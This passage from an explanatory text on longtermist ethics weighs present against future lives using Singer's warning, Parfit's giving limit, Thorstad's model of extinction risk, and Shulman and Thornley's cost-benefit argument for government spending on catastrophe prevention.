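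Partiality toward people alive today can reverse this comparison, but it doesn't always. If each future life counts 1/500 as much as a present one, the 80,000 future lives count for only 160, so saving 1,000 people today is better. But if the money reduced the risk by one in a million, the future lives would count for 160,000, and reducing the risk would be better.

The people who lose out may be poor. Southan (2022), in *Summary*, outlines an argument of Mogensen's that utilitarianism seems to require the well-off to improve the far future, and that this duty overrides any duty to people who are badly off now. Philosophers have often assumed that utilitarianism instead requires the well-off to give to people in extreme poverty.

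Peter Singer, a utilitarian who has long urged people to give more to the global poor, warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that if we look at everything in terms of human survival, present suffering can seem almost insignificant and nearly anything that improves our chances can seem justified. In the example above, reducing the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so by that measure alone it would be worth sacrificing a million people to achieve it.

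### Replies to the charge of endless sacrifice

Longtermists can reply that people have rights, so killing a million of them would be wrong even if it led to the best outcome. There may also be a limit to how much anyone has to give. Greaves and MacAskill's main example is a philanthropist who has already set aside some money and wants to know how to do the most good with it. Even if the answer is to help the far future, it doesn't follow that she should have set aside more.

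Parfit recommended a limit of this kind in place of discounting. If the limit is 10% of income, the living never owe more than that, however far ahead they look. They can spend that 10% where it does the most good, without discounting anyone's welfare.

But the limit protects only the people who give. The community with the eye operations has already set aside its £100,000, so the donors give nothing more if it waits, while today's patients go blind. To protect those patients, the community needs a separate duty to people in need now, such as a rule that it spends half of any fund on them. The exact share would be somewhat arbitrary, but so are most rules about how much to give to charity.

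Another reply is that our influence on the far future may be smaller than it seems. David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), shows that reducing extinction risk for a single century can be less valuable when that risk is high. Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds only f × v. Even removing all of it is worth no more than one extra century, because people who survive this century will face the same risk in the next.

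The result is very different if later centuries are safer. If the risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one, surviving this century is worth 10,000 centuries in expectation. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 100 centuries. So this version of the case for longtermism holds only if the future is large and we have reason to think that the danger will pass, or that what we do now will reduce it for a very long time.

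If a million donors each reduced the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, which is far from negligible. Some people would rather ignore tiny chances altogether, but if every donor did so, that reduction would be lost. It would be more reasonable to distrust the estimates, because it is hard to know whether a gift reduces the risk by one in a billion or not at all.

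The conflict also narrows when the same policies help people who are alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also in the 2025 collection, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley agree that one common longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and think that democratic governments therefore can't base policy on it. But nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters could kill many people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent these disasters, and that this spending would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would.

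Reducing the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points would save 8 million living people in expectation. If it cost $400 billion, that would be $50,000 per life, far less than rich countries are usually willing to pay to prevent a death. A government would have good reason to do this even if it gave no weight to anyone born later.

This leaves a conflict over measures that cost more than they are worth to the living, such as refuges that would help a few survivors rebuild after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. That would limit the sacrifice to what the living accept, though people born later might reasonably object that they had no say.
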